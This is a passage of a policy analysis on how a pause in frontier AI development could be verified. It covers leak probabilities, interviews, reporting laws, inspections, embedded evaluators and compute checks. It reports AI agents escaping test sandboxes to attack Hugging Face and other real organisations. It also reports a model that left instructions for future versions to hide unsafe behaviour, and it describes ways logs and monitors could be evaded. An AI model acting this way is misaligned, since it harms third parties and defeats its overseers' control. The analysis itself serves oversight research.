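Here N is the number of insiders, p is the chance that a given insider exposes the secret in a given year, and t is the number of years. The expected number of leaks is N × p × t, and the chance of no leaks is e^(−N × p × t).

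Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, and that the chance of exposure over that time was at least a half. That makes p about 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates to give conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret.

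With that value, a project that has 5,000 insiders for five years has about a 10% chance of exposure:

5,000 × 4.09 × 10^−6 × 5 ≈ 0.10

1 − e^(−0.10) ≈ 10%

With 200 insiders, the chance is only 0.4%. The table adds a project with twenty people, and shows what happens if p is higher.

| Chance of a leak per person per year | 5,000 insiders | 200 insiders | 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
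| 40.9 in a million (ten times the lowest) | 64% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest) | Over 95% | 22% | 2% |

In Grimes's original model, the chance that the secret had already come out could fall over time if insiders died or left, which is impossible because people can't unlearn it. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes the equations for changing numbers of insiders. The figures above assume a constant number, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

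The same method works for a project that grows, the case Grimes (2021) considers in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The chance of exposure depends on the total number of years that insiders spend keeping the secret. If a project starts with 200 people and adds 200 more at the start of each of the next four years, that total reaches 3,000 person-years after five years. At Grimes's lowest value of p, the chance of exposure by then is about 1.2%.

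The value of p is the weakest part of the calculation. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the numbers Grimes put into the model "completely unsupportable". Robbins (2017) also calls the research flawed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many others stayed secret. If only one in ten programmes like PRISM came to light within six years, p would be about 0.6 in a million, and the project with 5,000 insiders would have only a 1.5% chance of exposure.

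Another of Hagen's objections instead implies that p is too low, because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders when far fewer probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, p would be 100 times higher, and even the project with 200 insiders would have a 34% chance of exposure. The 10% and 0.4% are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. The comparison between them is more reliable, because a project with 1/25 as many insiders will be much less likely to leak unless its people are also much less loyal.

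Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, raised similar concerns. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. A lack of documents is less of a problem for a monitor with the right to inspect, which can act on a report that a newspaper couldn't prove. But the report must also arrive before the project finishes, and a leak in the fifth year is too late if the project needs only two.

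Rewards could raise p considerably. Snowden took enormous personal risks, and few people would do the same without a reward. More insiders might talk if they expected money and a safe home abroad. If rewards made each insider ten times as likely to talk, the chance of exposure for the larger project would rise from 10% to 64%. Rewards would also attract people who invent secret projects, so a monitor would have to check each report before acting on it.

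Foreign intelligence services also raise p by seeking out insiders with debts or grievances and trying to recruit them. What such an insider reveals may reach only one government, which might keep it secret to protect the source. Project leaders can lower the chance of a leak by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling each person as little as possible.

### Interviews and lie detectors

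Inspectors could also question researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that AI inspectors ask researchers whether they have done any prohibited work since the ban began, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own country overseeing the interview. Baker and colleagues expect inconsistencies to be one source of evidence. Ten colleagues who invented a story about last month's work would all have to remember the same details.

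Interviews before the Iraq war show how both sides can undermine this method. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room, so the inspectors couldn't tell whether the scientists were speaking freely. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes years earlier, so scientists who denied working on them were telling the truth, but the American government didn't believe them.

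A reliable lie detector would solve much of this problem, but none exists. Polygraphs record breathing, sweating and blood pressure, which can change because someone is lying or because an honest person is frightened of failing. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for their staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Aldrich Ames passed two of them while he was a CIA officer selling secrets to Moscow.

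In 2003, the American National Research Council used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, to illustrate the problem. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Making the test harder to fail would reduce the false alarms to about 40, but eight spies would pass. A monitor screening thousands of AI researchers for a few violators would face the same choice.

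Scher thinks even a weak signal could help decide whom to investigate further, and he recommends research into better lie detection. Relying on such a signal is reasonable if a failed test leads only to another interview, but it would be dangerous if officials treated the result as proof. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse a lie detector that worked.

Sting operations would test what people do rather than what they say. Scher describes investigators posing as recruiters for a secret project to see which researchers accept, or offering to rent chips from owners who should refuse. This might also deter people from joining real projects, since any offer could come from the police.

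### What happens when AI does the research

All of these methods become less useful if AI systems replace the people who might talk. The companies' own figures suggest that this has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models had written over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

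These figures come from companies that benefit from impressive results, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of who comes up with the ideas. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they fit OpenAI's figures, in which AI does much of the routine work while people choose the questions and judge the answers. A secret project would still need some experts today.

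A secret project might not need many skilled people. If AI let 200 people do the work of 5,000, the chance of exposure over five years in the leak model would fall from 10% to 0.4%. With twenty people, it would be 0.04%. The twenty-engineer project in James Miller's fictional scenario would become more realistic, provided it had enough chips.

Scher thinks that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a secret project will need only compute. This may be an overstatement, since people must still install the chips, guard the building and approve the budget. They could report that the site exists, but fewer of them would know what it was for, so their reports would be less useful than an engineer's.

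Automation does help a monitor in one way, because Scher points out that watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. An inspector could search everything an AI researcher's software assistant had written without reading anyone's private messages. But this works only on known chips, and a secret project would run its AI researchers on chips the monitor doesn't know about.

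### The civil-liberties objection

Nearly all of the tens of thousands of people with relevant skills would have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do a lot of harm by enforcing the rules badly.

In 2018, the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often for failing to disclose links to China, but several cases collapsed. In January 2022, they dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme the next month, after critics complained that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China, so a programme that looked for unusual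 careers and foreign contacts could easily make the same mistake.

Several proposed safeguards limit who can authorise a search and what inspectors learn from it. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve search warrants. Software could examine a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't see the rest. Baker and colleagues would keep whistleblowers' reports narrow and confidential. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any action taken through monitoring tools that can also enforce rules.

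These protections would be most reliable in countries with independent courts. Elsewhere, a government could use the treaty as an excuse to question people it already disliked, and a foreign judge might never hear about it. Whistleblower channels carry the least risk, as Scher also argues, because nobody has to search or question a researcher until someone makes a specific allegation. It makes sense to set up these channels first, and to require evidence about a particular person before reading her messages or giving her a polygraph.

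Baker and colleagues would also restrict monitoring to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This would exempt most university researchers, but it would also miss the small experiments that Barnett found behind many new methods. Covering those experiments would mean monitoring ordinary computer science departments.

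## Monitoring companies from the inside

Large companies are the easiest frontier developers to monitor. Their offices and most of their data centres have known addresses. Governments can order them to hand over documents, and investors expect audited accounts. A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about serious risks to its business. A large company also has thousands of employees who know something about its work, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

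A company's computers also keep detailed records. When many research teams share the same chips, software has to track who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in the online publication AI Frontiers, says that most AI companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. These records can show what a company's chips are computing, which satellites can't. But outsiders see them only if the law requires it or the company agrees.

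### What the law makes companies report

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main reporting laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

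The EU AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and exempts research and development before release. A developer that plans to sell a model may have to notify the Commission during training, but one that keeps the model for its own researchers may never have to.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this and also explains how the company follows the EU's rules.

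The California law also covers models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer decides what to assess, and the public doesn't see the summary.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The definition is narrow, covering only deaths and injuries from a loss of control or a theft of the model, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model broke into a website but injured nobody, the incident might not qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very small compared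 with what frontier developers spend on compute.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI legislation.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished writing a rule for regular reports.

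| Rule | Developers covered | What they report | When | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those putting a model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | The model's existence; serious incidents | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold | Mostly excluded |
| California | Above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk framework; summaries of internal-use risks; critical incidents | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Included |
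| New York, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Broadly as in California |
| US federal order, revoked in 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security, test results, cluster locations | Regular reports | Included |

None of these laws requires a company to announce that it is close to human-level AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found that companies are not required to disclose the vast majority of what the public would need to know about the automation of AI research, such as how much of its own research each company has automated. They would let companies choose whether to publish most of the scientific information, but want Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks.

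Two bills in Congress would cover models that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is more directly relevant to human-level AI. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report when an internal model had shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

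### What the companies noticed in 2026

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed anything to report. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, so a law that covered only released models would not have applied to that one.

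OpenAI took longer to notice a June intrusion into an Australian government portal, which it learned of in August. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the disclosure among a wave of similar admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

Other developers had the same problem. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

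Sometimes an outside tester noticed a problem before the company did. On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began an exercise in which AI agents attacked simulated networks. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI told it on 3 August, six days after detecting the transfers.

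Another testing partner, Irregular, told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website. The model had instructions to attack a fictional target and believed it had no internet access. But Irregular had misconfigured the test, and the target's name happened to match a real domain.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office described it as "entirely foreseeable". CBS News quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI's reply is right, no major developer fully knows what its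 systems are doing, which should worry a monitor more than the lawsuit does.

The suit could reveal information, since a court can order a company to produce internal documents. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than the state's AI act.

### Whole-lab inspection

If companies can miss what their own systems do, a monitor has reason to inspect the companies directly rather than wait for reports. AI Frontiers describes a "whole-lab inspection" arrangement in which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, and each would admit the other's inspectors to its leading companies.

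Some inspectors would work on site alongside researchers and data centre staff, and could question people and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. AI Frontiers compares this access to what a company's head of information security can see.

Unapproved training runs would be the easiest breach to catch. A large run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It would appear in the job records, and researchers waiting for chips would want to know who was using them.

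A ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves would be harder to enforce. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and find out what each is for. They could also limit how long AI agents work alone, track how much compute the company uses to run its own models, and stop those models from launching training runs.

Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, the later stage of training that develops particular skills and behaviour. They would test the model before and after, and check which skills the training data targeted. An agreement might allow training in medicine or in resisting misuse, while forbidding training that made the model much better at programming.

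Monitoring from inside a company would miss work done outside its declared sites and systems. AI Frontiers proposes using chip records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects. It claims more for these methods than the evidence supports, since even a small error in the chip records could hide a large cluster. The methods would probably also miss a researcher testing an idea on eight rented chips.

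### Whether inspectors need new technology

AI Frontiers argues that people can inspect whole labs without any new technology. It is replying to sceptics of a slowdown, who say that states won't accept inspections that expose their secrets, and that tools for checking a chip's work without revealing it can't yet withstand a hostile government. Inspectors can indeed read the logs that already exist, but inspections would still expose secrets, need scarce experts, and depend on records that the company controls.

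On secrecy, the article argues that a rival state could steal most of what inspectors would see. Employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers have many ways in. But stolen information is usually incomplete and out of date. Inspectors would get complete, current information and could ask the people who produced it to explain it. The country that was behind would gain more from inspections, and would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed.

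The article also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. The inspectors only needed a count, so the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. In an AI company, the records that show whether a training run broke the rules often also show how the run works. Checking compliance without revealing how the run works would require the immature tools that the approach in AI Frontiers is meant to avoid.

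Inspectors would also have to understand what they were reading. Few people can tell safety training from a disguised attempt to make the model more capable, and those who can are expensive to hire.

Inside monitors would also have far too much to read. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to read everything from this single incident.

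AI Frontiers therefore suggests that AI systems search the records and pass on anything suspicious. These systems could be the company's own or trusted ones from outside, but using the company's own would be risky. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Inspectors would want to run a different developer's model on hardware the company couldn't tamper with, and the company would have to let that model read its secrets.

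A company that wanted to cheat could also falsify the logs. It might label a forbidden run as routine testing, or use machines that don't report to the logging system. Inspectors could compare the logs with things that are harder to fake, such as the number of chips in the building and the power they draw, but the comparison would have to be precise. Suppose the logs for a site with 100,000 H100s accounted for 95% of its capacity. The missing 5% would be 5,000 H100s, which at the usual 40% efficiency could do:

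5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take:

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^18) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

Some chips are always idle or broken, so a 5% gap might not look suspicious.

Records can be incomplete even when a company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Their expertise allowed them to notice what was missing.

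With today's technology, whole-lab inspection could probably detect a large forbidden training run at a declared site. It is much less likely to detect a small run or a subtle breach of a rule about what a model may learn.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No government has tried whole-lab inspection, but two companies have begun to let outsiders in. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

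Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone.

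The table shows the arrangements the two companies had announced by mid-November. It leaves out Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with a team of six | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can redact |
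| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls, with a team of six over four months | Talks only to authorised staff; OpenAI can redact |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One run in the first phase, within agreed access |
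| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

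METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said was confidential and could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument, although the report lists the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too, so even a monitor with excellent access may find that the company doesn't know how close it is to automating its research.

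OpenAI's program is more limited. The company named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro quotes its promise of "deep access", which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. But Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's team was due to start in early December and can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

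Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that limits the scope of the evaluators' access to OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it looks bad. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

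These restrictions fall well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still meet the pledge in stages.

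The evaluators and companies had already argued over who would control the reports. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. METR and Redwood stood by the findings in their Hugging Face report, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had shaped how they drafted and redacted it. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not depend on companies for an invitation.

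Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators say embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

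Employees also need to feel safe talking to the evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

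The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right if an audit means checking everything, but six experts can investigate one important question thoroughly, as long as they choose it.

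### The White House accord

The companies have also promised the US government that they will submit to outside audits. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls should monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outsider should assess them, and a committee of the company's board should oversee the whole arrangement.

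The accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls it a lighter approach than Trump's order in June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord also doesn't explain how the outside reviews should work.

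A former official criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He worked for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, where agreements with companies had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say they "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. He argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The signatories' only firm commitment is to meet regularly to set standards.

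CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These commitments are easier to verify than the accord itself, because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who saw very little, because the accord doesn't set a minimum level of access.

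## Checking what a declared data centre has computed

Whole-lab inspection can show what a data centre's chips have computed, but it requires access to records that also reveal how the company trains its models. A company or state that won't allow this might still agree to prove specific claims, for example that it has trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such claims are difficult to check without seeing the model, the data or the code.

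### Rerunning parts of a training run

The best-known proposal, from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is meant to catch developers who lie about a training run as well as those who don't mention it.

Each AI chip would occasionally save a hash of the model held in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. An inspector who collects the hashes therefore learns almost nothing about the model, but can later check whether a file provided by the developer is the one that was on the chip.

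The developer keeps a training transcript of each run, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. When inspectors bring hashes from a sample of chips, the developer has to show where each one belongs in a declared run. A hash that fits no declared run suggests that the chip did work the developer didn't declare.

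The transcript might be false, so the verifier reruns segments of the computation. Starting from one checkpoint, the verifier applies the stated code to the stated data and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The rerun takes place on computers that both sides trust, which output only whether the segment passed. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks segments at random, after the developer has committed to the transcript and can no longer change it.

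Suppose that a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier checks n of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will find one with about 95% probability:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Shavit uses an expression of the same form to calculate how many chips to inspect. If 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips had worked on a secret run, and each had saved a snapshot of it, a random sample of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 5,000.

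The checks are feasible but take a lot of computing. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 87 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would cut this to about nine days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, which would fill 100,000 terabytes at one terabyte each.

Sampling works much better against large violations than small ones. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. The method therefore suits a limit on total compute, since a cheater would have to hide a lot of computing, but it is poorly suited to a ban on a small set of dangerous training data.

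The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If half of the false segments passed, the chance of catching the developer in the first example would fall from 95% to 78%. Different chips also round numbers differently, and a rerun of even an honest segment rarely gives exactly the same result. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a forger could try to stay within that tolerance. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this by having the original trainer record some of its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The method reproduced training exactly across different Nvidia chips, but only for small models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

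Shavit's scheme depends on several other assumptions. The chips' owner must be unable to tamper with the software that saves the snapshots. The chip register must be complete enough that nobody can assemble a large untracked cluster. A forbidden run must require many specialised chips for a long time, because the scheme deliberately excludes consumer devices. The verifier must also confirm that the first checkpoint was untrained, since a developer could otherwise hide earlier training in it. Even if all these conditions hold, inspectors find a violation only after some of the computing has taken place.

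### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe a broader scheme that divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the properties the rules require, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that no large sites are hidden. A cheater will exploit the task the verifier does worst, so even excellent checks on declared training runs achieve little if the developer can use another building undetected.

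Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence activities. They think a full version of any one layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and they describe the six as largely independent.

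If six independent layers each caught a violation half the time, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But taps and sensors probably aren't fully independent, because both need trusted computers to analyse what they record. A flaw in those computers could undermine both layers.

### Security features in the chips

A chip with secure boot checks its software when it starts and runs only software with an approved digital signature. Some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing so that even the owner of the building can't read it. The chip can then issue a signed statement of which software it loaded.

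These features could record what a chip runs in more detail than any outside device. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected part of the chip. The software would check whether the chip is running a particular model, or whether it is being used for training, and send out only a yes or no.

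The main difficulty is that the verifier has to trust the chip. A manufacturer, or a government with influence over it, could build in a hidden weakness. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop ways to check, by scanning, that a finished chip matches its published design. Researchers also still need a reliable way to show that a chip that loaded approved software ran only the declared job. Older chips without adequate protection might need replacing, which would be extremely expensive with tens of millions of H100-equivalents in use.

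China is unlikely to trust features that American companies design. Free Times notes that Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed ways to track AI chips and disable them remotely. The suspicion is understandable, since a chip that lets a foreign government verify what it is running might also let that government control it.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Because it sits outside the chip, engineers can add it to existing hardware, and each side can inspect its design.

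Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor could later demand a particular piece to check in a private facility. The auditor could use the hash to tell whether the operator had altered the data in the meantime.

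For example, an operator might claim that a site only answers customers' questions with a model that has passed safety tests. The auditor picks some of the recorded questions, runs them through the approved model, and compares the answers with those the site sent out. If they differ by more than rounding errors can explain, the site may be running another model.

Taps at the edge of a site are cheap because relatively little data passes through. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $400,000 for a $4 billion site. But training can take place entirely inside the building, where the chips exchange far more data than they send out. Cankaya expects that taps on this internal traffic would have to be introduced gradually. Random sampling would reduce the work, since an operator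 who doesn't know which cable the auditor will check next has to follow the rules on all of them.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how a verification system might work without a processor that both sides trust. Taps collect the evidence, and separate computers with no connection to any network evaluate it. The design's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Generating such a proof takes much more computing than the original calculation. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* acknowledges that recent analyses consider the technique impractical for frontier models, but argues that the problem is how people have tried to use it. It proposes combining a training plan fixed in advance with observations of network traffic.

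A more ambitious device would sit next to each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's work, with both sealed in one enclosure. Together, these processors could count the FLOP in a run spread across thousands of chips. According to the paper, engineers still have to develop both the enclosure and the processor.

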